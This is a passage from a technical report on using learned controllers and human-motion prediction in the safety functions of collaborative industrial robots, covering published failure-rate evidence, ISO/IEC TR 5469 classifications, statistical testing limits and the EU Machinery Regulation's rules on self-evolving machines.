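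Thumm and colleagues say that a low failure rate is necessary but not sufficient for PL d. The system has a single channel, so it can't meet category 3 by itself. It would also need diagnostics and protection against systematic software errors. The median processing time was 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, and the researchers leave real-time guarantees to future work.

The claimed 99.999 percent confidence applies only to the narrow test conditions. All the test movements came from one person in a public dataset, and the researchers removed any faster than 2 metres per second. They also assumed that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour, but at the gearbox bench it might be 30. If failures rose in proportion, the bound for the learned version would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is only PL a.

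This kind of estimate also weakens the argument that a fixed layer can bound a changing controller. The induction proof holds for any controller as long as its assumptions are true. The failure rate measures how often an assumption is false when it matters, which depends on where the robot goes. Thumm and colleagues calculated the rate for one recorded pick-and-place movement. If online learning led the robot to work closer to people, the rate could rise without any change to the shield. An integrator would have to calculate the rate for the worst movements the controller could learn, or limit how long the arm may spend near people.

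### Harm outside the proof

If all its assumptions hold, SARA shield keeps the energy of the robot's impacts below the chosen limits, whatever the controller has learned. It doesn't check whether the movement is useful. The robot could repeatedly bring the wrong housing, or leave a screw loose in a gearbox that later fails, without exceeding these limits.

The shield also models the arm and its tool, but not a part that has come loose. Emergency braking could make a part more likely to come loose, since in the 2022 simulation it was five times as hard as normal braking. A gripper that holds a housing securely in ordinary movement might drop it during a verified stop, so the integrator would have to test the grip at the shield's braking limits.

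Some tools are dangerous at any speed. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that used learned controllers to insert and solder cables on an electric-motor production line. Working without a fence, it made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. One arm carried a soldering iron, which can burn a hand even with almost no kinetic energy, so a shield for that arm would have to prevent contact altogether.

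Kim and colleagues also put a neural network in the protective layer. It detects people and objects from laser measurements, slows the robot to 70 percent of its normal speed when something enters an outer zone, and stops it when something enters the inner one. They describe this monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. SARA shield's induction argument would not guarantee safety if the network made a detection error, because the protective layer relies on the network to detect whether anyone needs protection.

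A person can also get hurt by reacting to a robot that never touches them. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) had a robot arm approach people who were busy with a quiz on a tablet. They used the reactions of 29 people to set speed limits intended to keep startle and surprise below 15 percent, then tested the limits with 11 people. The limits worked at distances of 10 cm or more. At the closest position, about 4 cm from the fingertips, one rater saw signs of startle or surprise in 25 percent of approaches and the other in 50 percent, even though the arm moved at only 0.03 metres per second.

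A 12 kg mass at that speed carries about 0.005 joules, a quarter of the lowest limit in SARA shield's table. The raters counted raised eyebrows and relieved smiles as well as sudden movements, so the percentages overstate the physical danger. SARA shield would account for a worker flinching toward the arm, up to the human speed it assumes, but not for a worker recoiling into a fixture.

SARA shield keeps the arm moving in situations where other methods would stop it, so people spend more time beside a moving machine. Its developers measured efficiency, force and energy, but not how stressed workers felt after a shift with the arm repeatedly passing close to them.

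## Intention prediction inside the safety function

SARA shield protects workers by assuming a top speed for their movements and allowing for every place a hand could reach. It doesn't need to predict what they intend, but it takes up a lot of space around the bench. Some developers hope to reduce that space by using a prediction of the worker's next movement to set how close the arm may come or how fast it may go, which makes the prediction part of the safety function.

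### What Algorized and KUKA demonstrated

At the CES trade show in January 2026, the Swiss start-up Algorized and the robot maker KUKA presented what they call the Predictive Safety Engine. According to Algorized's launch announcement (2026), the engine senses people with radio waves instead of cameras. The demonstration used a millimetre-wave radar from Texas Instruments. Algorized claims its software can tell people from robots and other objects, even in smoke, poor light and clutter. It also claims the software can detect breathing and heartbeat, so it can register a worker who isn't moving.

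The engine is supposed to use the person's path, posture and angle of approach to predict whether they are about to hand something over, walk past or get into danger. The robot then changes speed accordingly, "without ever stopping".

Detecting breath would be valuable even without the prediction, for instance when a worker kneels motionless behind a box, and it is the easier claim to test. Algorized gives neither an error rate for the prediction nor a figure for how far ahead the engine predicts. It advertises "zero latency", which no sensor can achieve. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Algorized and Asahi Kasei Microdevices Partner to Advance Edge AI Radar Sensing* gives a more believable latency of under 100 milliseconds for a version meant for forklifts and mobile robots. A hand reaching at 2 metres per second moves up to 20 cm in that time.

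The only safety certificate in the launch announcement is for the radar. It is rated SIL 2, a grade in the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 that covers the same range of failure rates as PL d. A certification report on Texas Instruments radar sensors lists the same model. However, Texas Instruments' *Functional Safety for mmWave Sensors* leaves the safety analysis and certification of the complete system to the customer. The radar's certificate is evidence that the chip handles its own faults, but not that the software can correctly infer from a fault-free radar signal that someone is about to hand over a part.

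Neither company appears to have announced a safety certificate for the engine since then. In February, GGBA's *Algorized raises USD 13 million to advance Physical AI for industrial robotics* (2026) reported the start-up's new funding. Algorized plans to spend part of it on deliveries to industrial customers and on advancing its intent-prediction models, according to MassRobotics' *Algorized Secures Series A to Build the Edge-Native Nervous System*. In July, KUKA (2026) publicised a certificate for its operating system, iiQKA.OS2. That certificate is for "Security Level 2", which concerns resistance to cyberattack and is separate from SIL 2, despite the similar name.

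Algorized also does not say whether a conventional, certified stop stays active underneath the engine. If it does, a wrong prediction mostly wastes time, and the engine is a productivity tool despite the word "safety" in its name. If the engine replaces that stop or relaxes its settings, the worker's safety depends on the prediction.

### Two research systems and a person detector

*A Hybrid Architecture for Safe Human–Robot Industrial Tasks* (Lettera, Costa and Callegari, 2025) describes a system at the Marche Polytechnic University in Ancona that uses estimated motion directly in calculating the protective separation distance. Twelve infrared cameras track reflective markers on workers' gloves around a laboratory of about 80 square metres. A Kalman filter then estimates each hand's velocity by combining every new measurement with a forecast that assumes the hand keeps its present velocity.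 The researchers call this intention estimation, but it involves no machine learning and no list of goals.

In place of the standard's fixed walking speed, the formula uses the part of the hand's velocity that points toward the robot:

human travel = speed toward the robot × (reaction time + stopping time)

The robot runs at full speed when the hand is at least twice the protective distance away, slows in proportion as the hand comes closer, and stops at the protective distance. It also stops whenever the hand is within 30 cm.

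When the hand moves away, its speed toward the robot counts as negative, so the protective distance shrinks. With the UR10e values used earlier, an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.55 seconds to stop and needs 60 cm plus the distance the hand travels toward it in that time. A hand retreating at 1 metre per second subtracts 55 cm, which reduces the required distance to 5 cm. The 30 cm minimum then applies instead, and the arm is allowed to run at full speed when the hand is just outside it. A worker who draws a hand back and then reaches in again could meet an arm that has not slowed down.

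Lettera and colleagues report that their tracking system measures a glove's position with an accuracy of 0.2 mm. They don't report how far the glove strays from the filter's forecast, and a safety case would need that figure. Their system also sent positions only 20 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 metres per second travelled 10 cm between updates, 500 times the reported accuracy.

Lettera and colleagues' evidence consists of two demonstrations, lasting about 40 and 60 seconds, in which the robot slowed and stopped as designed. They did no comparison run, so they have no measurement to support the "significant improvements in productivity" claimed in the abstract. They acknowledge that the cameras lose a glove when something hides it completely. When a glove leaves the scene, the list of positions sent to the robot gets shorter, and they don't explain how the robot would distinguish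 a hidden hand from a worker who has left.

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, researchers at Johannes Kepler University in Linz tried to do without gloves. Their neural networks locate the worker in images from a camera that records both colour and depth. The system uses learning only to find where the body is now, and it keeps the standard's assumed speeds of 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second instead of forecasting movement. The paper is relevant here because it measures how wrong learned perception can be.

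The researchers tested four types of network against motion capture of one person standing, sitting and moving. The best type, which labels each pixel with a body part, kept depth errors below 15 cm and sideways errors below about 5 cm up to about 4 metres from the camera. At 6 metres, depth errors for some body parts exceeded half a metre.

Even the smaller figures are less reassuring than they look, because the study's "upper" error is the mean offset plus one standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, about one in six is larger than that. The latency figures have a similar weakness. They are based on the longest delay seen in five minutes of measurement, but ISO 13849-1 requires the worst case, as the researchers point out.

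The errors also grew when something partly hid an arm and when a seated person far from the camera stretched their arms out. In certain poses, one method failed to find a person at all. A robot working beside someone who often sits with outstretched arms would get much more than the average share of errors.

In a screwdriving task on an engine block, the best network cut cycle time by more than 15 percent compared with a laser scanner. The trial had one subject and ten repetitions per method. The study describes its framework as "not a certified or deployable safety system".

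*PROTECT*, a prototype from Fraunhofer IKS and another Fraunhofer institute, needs its AI to do even less. A camera system detects people and distinguishes them from automated vehicles. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the outer zone, slows when they enter the middle one and stops when they enter the inner one. Vehicles don't affect its speed. Conventional motion detection, which doesn't use AI, runs alongside to detect people the AI misses because they are partly hidden or wearing unfamiliar protective gear.

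The motion detector covers some of the network's mistakes better than others. If the network misses a walking person, the motion detector can still react. If the network labels that person a vehicle, the motion detector only confirms that something is moving, and the arm may keep its speed. Both could miss a person who stands still in an unfamiliar suit. The institutes presented the project to users and to representatives of the testing organisation TÜV at the end of 2025. Fraunhofer IKS writes that the safety of AI components "remains an open issue".

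| System | What it estimates | Published error figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorized and KUKA | Presence, vital signs and intent | None | Certificate for the radar only |
| Marche | Velocity of each hand | 0.2 mm for tracking, none for the forecast | Laboratory demonstration |
| Linz | Present position of body parts | Under 15 cm in depth up to 4 m | Feasibility study |
| PROTECT | Whether an object is a person or a vehicle | None | Prototype |

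None of the four comes with a figure for how often a worker moves farther toward the robot than the system allowed for, which is the most important figure for prediction. Thumm and colleagues estimated something close to it for their learned motion prediction, but they used only one person's recorded movements and one robot path.

### Sorting AI by its role

The main guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that contains advice rather than requirements. According to the report, mature functional safety standards don't yet deal with AI, and some forbid it.

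TR 5469 sorts each use of AI in two ways, first by role, which it calls the usage level. The examples here apply these levels to the gearbox bench.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Learning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network decides how close the worker may come | Offline only |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the scanner for faults | Offline only |
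| B1 | Used only to develop a function that decides automatically | A learning tool works out stopping thresholds | Offline only |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | Software proposes a protective field for an engineer to review | Offline only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A scheduler changes how often the arm has to stop for someone | Offline only |
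| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Isolated software predicts when to reorder bearings | Online possible |

The second way to classify AI is by how well engineers can assure its safety. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are enough only when engineers add other methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. ISO/IEC expects deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III.

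The Marche filter would probably be Class I, because engineers chose its few parameters by hand and can follow every step of the calculation. The Linz networks would be Class II at best. Yet the filter is the one that forecasts movement, and a review could confirm that its software works perfectly even though workers don't always move at the constant velocity it assumes. The class describes how well engineers can examine the technology, so a model they can fully examine may still predict human behaviour badly.

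The table also affects robots that keep their predictions out of the safety function. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Most robots that infer a worker's goal fit that description, since a wrong guess can send the arm toward the worker and trigger a stop. RAPIDDS, which retrains after every cycle, would then be at level C, where the table allows only offline learning.

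A safety shield around the learner might justify level D, which requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". The induction proof supports this classification, but the learner can still affect a camera-based shield's failure rate by changing how often the arm goes near people. An integrator who wants online learning would have to limit this effect or argue that it is negligible. ISO/IEC's text is a little less strict than its table, and recommends only that engineers consider self-changing systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.

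A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which contains the examples, reached stage 30.60 on 11 April 2026, when the comment period on its committee draft closed. Publication is stage 60.60. Part 1, which contains the requirements, matters more to an integrator, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still lists it as a project. Until Part 1 is published, a supplier and a testing body have to agree case by case on how much evidence is enough.

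### Three million hours

One obvious kind of evidence is a long record without accidents. Suppose a supplier wants to show that its predictor causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of PL d. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 percent confidence, T has to be long enough that a predictor right at the limit would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

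T = ln(20) / λ = 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ per hour = 3 million hours

A single robot running day and night would need 342 years to accumulate the required hours without a dangerous failure. One such failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A design that relies on ISO's stricter rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ instead of the category 3 architecture would need 6.8 million hours, or 772 years, even with no dangerous failures.

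A fleet makes these figures more attainable. A thousand benches that each work 4,000 hours a year would collect three million hours in nine months. But hours in which nobody comes near the arm don't test how well the system predicts people, so encounters must be as frequent in the test as in real work. If a worker approaches 20 times an hour, the system must handle 60 million approaches in those three million hours without a dangerous failure.

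### Why hours alone don't settle it

The calculation treats failures as random, which makes sense for hardware, but prediction errors are systematic, like those of the scanner software that missed kneeling workers. A fixed model repeats its mistake whenever the same situation recurs, so its failure rate depends on where the robot works and with whom.

Suppose the predictor has never learned that people lunge after falling parts. The supplier tests it for three million hours without a dangerous failure in a plant where the trays have raised edges that keep bearings from rolling off. A second plant uses the same model and code, but its trays are flat, and at each bench a worker lunges after a bearing about once every 80 hours. If the arm is dangerously close in one lunge out of a hundred, the predictor fails dangerously about once every 8,000 hours, a rate 125 times the limit for PL d.

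Testing is still useful. If the tested situations are a fair sample of those to come, systematic errors turn up in the test about as often as they will in use, and the formula still works. ISO/IEC discusses extending such statistical arguments to AI but calls the approach relatively novel. It is hard to show that the sample is fair, because the rare movements that matter most are also most likely to be missing, and ISO/IEC notes that what is missing from the data cannot be learned.

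A sample that was representative at first may not stay so. In what ISO/IEC calls data drift, the inputs move away from those used in training, for example because the lighting changes or someone replaces a sensor. In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. ISO/IEC gives an example that would also fit the gearbox bench, in which a model judges how close an operator may safely come to a machine, and then somebody raises the machine's speed. Workers may also change their habits once they get used to a robot that gives way to them. A fleet that collects its three million hours in the first nine months would have mostly recorded people who were still getting to know the robot.

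### What each update does to the evidence

Online learning makes the problem much worse, because each update replaces the model on which the failure record was collected. If a predictor updates itself every night, a full 24 hours without a dangerous failure supports an upper bound of 3.0/24, or about 0.12 dangerous failures per hour, at 95 percent confidence. That is 125,000 times the limit for PL d. If a thousand robots share each nightly update, their pooled record lowers the bound to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is still too high for PL a. If each robot learns from its own worker, the thousand models differ and their records can't be pooled.

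Treating each version as completely new is too strict, since a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged. But the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to the size of its effect. In the earlier example of the drifting hand, lowering one factor from three to two made a robot wait where it had moved the week before. To catch changes like that, a supplier could replay a library of recorded movements after each update, though this would test only the situations already in the library.

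ISO/IEC warns that repeated reinforcement with common observations can steer a model away from "less frequent, but still real, behaviours". A predictor trained on a thousand ordinary reaches for every lunge may become more accurate on average but worse at predicting lunges. A supplier would naturally monitor average accuracy, and so would see only the improvement.

### Keeping AI out of the safety function

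In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman argues that AI may choose a robot's route, but a separate layer with "defined, verifiable logic" must decide when the robot stops. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*. He writes that an AI-based safety system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. His examples are warehouse vehicles weighing 3,000 pounds, but the argument applies equally to a robot arm at a workbench.

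AI can recover much of the time lost when fixed rules stop the robot while nobody is in danger, and it can do so from outside the safety function. This gives supporters of separation a good answer to the usual objection that fixed rules waste time. Faroni and colleagues' task scheduler recovered time without any change to the safety system, so nobody had to certify its network.

Bearman's own accident example complicates his case. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. He writes that the robot did exactly what its designers intended, and that the safety system had never accounted for the robot's cargo. The failure was systematic, and he doesn't attribute it to AI. Verifiable logic can leave out a situation just as training data can, although an engineer can at least read the logic and look for what is missing.

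### Letting it in under conditions

The case for allowing AI in the safety function is that it could detect people whom conventional sensors miss. A scanner that monitors a single plane may not register a worker who kneels below it, and a motion detector may overlook someone who stands still. If a learned detector finds those people, excluding it leads to avoidable injuries as well as lost time. The car industry has already moved toward allowing AI. The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers how to apply the industry's functional safety standard to AI systems in road vehicles.

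Supporters propose using safeguards rather than trusting a single network. TR 5469 discusses redundant and diverse channels, and a supervising function that keeps the AI within safe limits. Together with a frozen model, these would answer many of Bearman's objections, though each has a weakness when the AI predicts what people will do.

Redundancy helps only to the extent that the channels fail independently. If two detectors each miss one person in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, both miss one person in a million. If a shared cause, such as a person standing still in an unfamiliar suit, makes the second detector miss 1 percent of the people the first one misses, both miss about eleven in a million. Two networks trained on the same recordings would probably share far more of their misses. For this reason, PROTECT's pairing of a network with conventional motion detection is a better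 design, but the institutes would have to measure how many misses the two methods share.

A monitor can catch a bad forecast by comparing it with what the worker does next. The system can then go back to assuming that the worker is walking quickly toward the robot, but that requires a separation of 1.48 metres when the robot's arm moves at 1 metre per second, and the forecast may already have let the arm come much closer. A monitor is more useful if, while the worker is still far away, it detects conditions in which forecasts tend to fail, such as when the worker's arm is hidden or their posture is unfamiliar.

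Test results stay valid for the software if the model is frozen rather than updated every night. But conditions in the plant still drift, so the supplier eventually has to retrain and revalidate the model, regardless of what European approval rules may require.

The two sides disagree less when the AI can only add caution. Suppose a certified monitor sets the robot's maximum speed, and a predictor may lower it but never raise it. If the predictor misses a lunge, the worker still has the monitor's full protection. TR 5469 allows for this at level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical. Bearman's rule would permit it too, as long as the monitor works independently. Some side effects would need to be assessed, such as more frequent braking with a heavy part in the gripper.

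However, a predictor that can only slow the robot down doesn't deliver the "high-speed productivity" that Algorized advertises. The gain in speed comes from letting the arm move faster or closer to the person than a worst-case rule would allow, and there is the least evidence for using a predictor this way. Detecting where a person is now, with a second, different kind of sensor as a check, looks like a reasonable candidate for certification, but predicting what the person will do next does not on present evidence.

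A supplier could start to change that by running the predictor in the background while a certified monitor protects the workers. Bajrami and colleagues did something similar when they recorded workers in two factory cells with laser scanners still protecting them. The supplier could log every forecast, compare it with what the worker did, and count the cases in which relying on the forecast would have led to a collision. The count would still be incomplete, because the recorded workers are reacting to a robot that stops early, and they may move differently around one that doesn't.

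## Risk assessment and European law when behaviour changes after installation

A predictor that runs in the background doesn't affect how the robot moves, so the integrator's risk assessment stays valid. But if the robot acts on what it has learned, by its second year it may behave differently around the worker than it did when the integrator assessed it. Somebody has to decide whether the old assessment still covers it.

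### Assessing a bench where the handovers can change

Suppose the robot at the gearbox bench hands the worker five parts for each gearbox: a housing, a bearing, a seal, a cover and a tray of screws. It can use four handover places. It starts with a fixed order and one place for each part, then learns which orders and places shorten the cycle.

Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk assessment, the assessor sets the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates each risk, evaluates whether it needs reducing, and reduces it if so. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes nearly the same sequence a legal duty for the manufacturer, which for a finished installation is usually the integrator.

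The limits include the space, the users, the machine's lifetime and its intended use. ISO 10218-2:2025 adds inputs specific to robots, requiring the integrator to work through 22 types of task and the contacts between robot and person that could occur during them. The limits also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Hartmann and colleagues count among the main additions to the scope of Part 1 in 2025. The Machinery Regulation defines such misuse as use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A robot that infers goals can be misused in new ways. For example, a worker who finds that a feint toward the left tray makes the arm set off early will probably do it again.

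Five parts can arrive in 120 different orders. If each can arrive at any of four places, there are 122,880 possible cycles, too many to assess one by one. However, most hazards depend only on the current handover and the one before it. That leaves 20 combinations of part and place, and 320 ways of getting from one to the next. Kirschner and colleagues needed 0.87 hours per body part and position, so measuring two body parts for all 20 handovers would take about 35 hours. The integrator could simulate the 320 transitions to look for places where the arm might trap someone.

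The next step is to list what could go wrong. The arm may lower the housing onto the worker's hand at the place nearest the bench edge. The gripper may let go before the worker has a firm hold. At the farthest place, the worker has to twist to take each part, which becomes harmful when repeated several hundred times a shift. Some hazards depend on the order of events, such as a housing arriving while the worker is still pressing in a bearing.

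Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether they could avoid the harm. ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels (PL), has a decision tree that turns a risk estimate into a required level. For the hand at the bench edge, the integrator has to consider what would happen if the protection failed. At 1 metre per second, the contact formula gives a force of about 950 newtons, enough to treat the injury as serious, and a trapped hand can't get away. The tree therefore gives PL d if exposure is rare and PL e if it is frequent, with the dividing line usually at once every 15 minutes.

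Suppose the robot used that place once every 20 minutes when the integrator assessed it, but has since learned to use it in every cycle. It makes no new movements, but the required performance level has risen from d to e. An integrator who adopted ISO 10218's default of PL d without doing this calculation would have no reason to notice the change.

If the risk is too high, the integrator has to reduce it in a fixed order of priority:

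1. Change the design, for example by removing the bench-edge place from the robot's list.
2. Add protective measures, such as a force limit or a safety-rated boundary.
3. Tell the workers about whatever risk remains, and train them if necessary.

Then the process starts again, because a solution can create a new problem. Without the bench-edge place, the robot may learn to use the far one more often, which would make the worker twist more.

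### What three Korean assessments left out

A risk assessment finds only the hazards that the assessors think to look for. In South Korea, Lee, Shin and Lim compared three real assessments with the causes of past robot accidents in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (2021). They interviewed three experts from electronics manufacturers with more than 1,000 workers each, then examined the firms' documents and visited the sites. The three assessments they chose covered a line that makes camera modules for smartphones, a cell that machines mould cores with electrical discharges, and the installation and testing of a robot that flips glass panels.

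| | Camera modules | Mould cores | Panel-flipping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the robot | Under 2 m, no barrier | Under 1.5 m, no barrier | Worker inside the barrier |
| Method | ISO 12100 with a risk graph | 4M | 4M |
| Mechanical hazards | 21 | 3 | 22 |
| Electrical or chemical hazards | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ergonomic hazards | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Managerial or work environment hazards | 0 | 4 | 3 |
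| Personal factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 10 | 33 |

None of the 70 hazards concerned the workers' psychology, abilities or habits. Yet when Lee and colleagues classified 369 Korean robot accidents, they judged that unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, was the direct cause of 237. They traced much of that behaviour to haste, workload, fatigue and similar pressures, and concluded that assessments should cover personal factors.

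Missing headings on a form don't fully explain the gap. Two of the assessments used 4M, a Korean method named after Man, Machine, Media and Management, so the assessors had a heading for people and still recorded no personal factors. Lee and colleagues overstate the gap, however, when they write that the three assessments also left out factors related to the job. Their own classification counts management and the work environment as job factors, and two of the assessments include hazards of those kinds.

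The study is weak evidence that better assessments would have prevented the accidents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that three cases from large electronics firms can't represent the industry. The accidents happened at other sites, so nobody knows whether the assessments there had the same gap. The researchers also inferred the mental state of injured workers from statistics and investigation reports, without data on their age, experience or type of employment. The label "unsafe behaviour" can also put too much blame on workers. If they often reach into a robot's space to remove a jammed part, the layout may be more at fault than their haste. Under ISO 12100, the integrator would change the layout first.

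Even so, leaving a worker's handedness, pace and fatigue out of a risk assessment matters more when the robot adapts. With a fixed program, these factors affect only how the worker moves. With RAPIDDS, the system that learns which hand a person uses, the worker's habits also change the robot's path, so an assessment that ignores them leaves out part of what controls the robot.

European law will also require manufacturers to consider some of these factors. Under the Machinery Regulation's ergonomics clause, they must allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, and minimise psychological stress. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour (the Regulation's term for behaviour that changes through machine learning) must respond appropriately to people's words, gestures and movements. It must also communicate what it is going to do and why. At the gearbox bench,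 a light at the next handover place might meet part of that requirement, but would not explain why the robot had chosen that place.

### When a learned change needs a new assessment

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Its main rule for learning machines is that the original risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale "as an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. The Regulation's preamble adds software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. An integrator who lets the robot learn new handover places must therefore assess the places it could foreseeably learn, as well as those it uses on the first day.

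Changes that nobody foresaw come under a separate rule on "substantial modification". A change made after the machine enters service is substantial only if it meets several conditions together:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

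Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machinery and has to assess its conformity again. The definition of a substantial modification excludes many changes. If the robot learns a more dangerous path and the employer can fix the problem by restoring an earlier model, the change isn't substantial, however dangerous the path was.

| Change at the gearbox bench | Probable consequence |
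|---|---|
| The robot updates its estimate of which gearbox the worker is building | None, if the integrator assessed the full range of responses |
| The planner learns a new order among the assessed handovers | None, if the assessment covered the transitions and how often they occur |
| The planner learns a handover place that the integrator never assessed | The integrator's original assessment may have been inadequate |
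| The supplier installs a new model that it planned from the start | Covered if the original assessment included the update |
| The employer fits a heavier gripper, which requires another scanner and changes to the safety controller | Probably a substantial modification by the employer |

As the third row shows, the rule fits learning badly. The Regulation places the duty on a "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and a learning algorithm is neither. An integrator who switched on a function that searches for new places also could not easily call the change unforeseen. The most natural reading is that the integrator remains responsible for failing to assess or prevent something the machine was designed to do. Integrators therefore have a strong reason to restrict what the robot may learn.

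Employers also have duties that don't depend on these definitions. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work requires them to assess the risks their workers face and to keep protection up to date as circumstances change. If a robot's path becomes more dangerous, the employer has to act even if the robot's legal status stays the same.

### Locking everything except the choices

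The practical answer is to assess a fixed range of speeds, spaces, tools and tasks, and to let the robot learn only within that range. The Machinery Regulation comes close to requiring this. A self-evolving control system must not cause the machine to act beyond "its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

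At the gearbox bench, the integrator might cap the arm's speed at 0.58 metres per second, the limit for the worker's chest. A boundary could keep the housing high enough above the bench that it can't trap a hand. The integrator would approve one gripper, the five parts and the 20 assessed handovers, and leave the planner to choose among them. A checksum would reveal any change to the locked settings.

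A safety controller can enforce some parts of this envelope much better than others. It can measure speed and position, and stop the arm at a boundary whatever the planner commands. But it usually has no safety-rated way to detect whether the gripper is holding the blunt housing or the sharp-edged cover. Unless the integrator adds one, or a fixture that can present only the right part, enforcing the list of approved tasks depends on the same ordinary software that does the learning.

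Risk can also rise inside the envelope. The robot that came to use the bench-edge place in every cycle stayed within its limits for speed, space, tool and task. A robot that learned to wait less between handovers would also stay within them. If it cut 12 seconds of waiting from a 100-second cycle, the worker would have to assemble about 41 gearboxes an hour instead of 36, although the arm moved no faster. Under the Regulation, manufacturers are to avoid "a machine-determined work rate", which a limit on the arm's speed does not prevent.

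The envelope also restricts only the robot's behaviour, so the worker's can still change. After months of taking parts on the left, a worker may start leaning left before the arm arrives. If the planner then switches to the right, the integrator will have approved both handovers, but the risk assessment was based on a worker standing upright.

An integrator can deal with part of this by setting limits on frequencies too. The assessment could specify how many handovers per hour are allowed at each location, the shortest acceptable cycle, and how many protective stops per shift are normal. If the robot went outside these ranges, learning would pause until someone had reviewed the assessment. These counts are easy to collect, and the integrator could use them to detect the change from d to e that the speed and position limits miss, but not a new habit of leaning unless it also caused more stops.

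The records the Regulation requires are less useful for this purpose. Manufacturers must enable logs of interventions and safety software versions, kept for five years, and records of safety-related decisions by self-evolving systems, kept for one year. Both exist so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. The second requirement covers only software that performs safety functions, so it would not cover an ordinary planner's decision to start using a different handover place.

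### When an outside body has to check

Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machinery themselves, but Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists exceptions. Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers of these products must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The body can examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check an individual machine.

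For built-in systems, the obligation covers only the learning system, not the whole machine. If a component has already passed such an assessment as a separate product, the integrator doesn't have to repeat it when adding the component to a robot cell.

Part B of the annex includes conventional devices that detect people. Their manufacturers can do without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of Part A products must use a notified body even if they fully comply with a standard.

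Much therefore depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation doesn't define. The testing firm Intertek (2025) points out that the phrase might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or it might also cover the far more common models that learn during development and then stay fixed. In webinar questions and answers published by the European standards body CEN (2024), one participant took the narrower view that the phrase refers to further learning during operation.

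The preamble supports both readings. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen network. But the software must also be programmed only to execute certain automated functions, an odd description of a network trained on thousands of images. Two of the reasons given for stricter treatment, dependence on data and opacity, apply as much to a frozen network as to one that is still learning.

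The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better, but the wider one fits the technical evidence, since a frozen predictor can repeat a systematic error that ordinary functional safety methods fail to find. A supplier of a frozen predictor would be safer from a legal challenge if it involved a notified body.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page last updated on 11 November 2026, the group drafting the Commission's guide had not yet agreed on its text about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's expert group endorsed four other chapters on 5 November. One of them deals with control systems, but it covers only the points on outside influences and software logs, not the rule on settings that change during learning. The guide won't be legally binding even when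 it is complete.

Harmonised standards don't fill the gap either. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that reviewers were checking about 670 existing standards against the Regulation. The Commission planned to add restrictions where those standards fall short of new requirements, such as those on AI safety. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a product that must meet the new AI requirements may need a supplementary one.

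The same minutes record a dispute that could affect every robot without a fence. France argued that the Regulation requires physical barriers, and that the draft revision of ISO 12100 is incompatible with it because the draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. Some participants replied that guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution. The group agreed that the draft needed better alignment with the law. Read strictly, the French position would be hard to reconcile with collaborative applications, where the worker must be able to reach the moving arm.

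### Where the AI Act still applies

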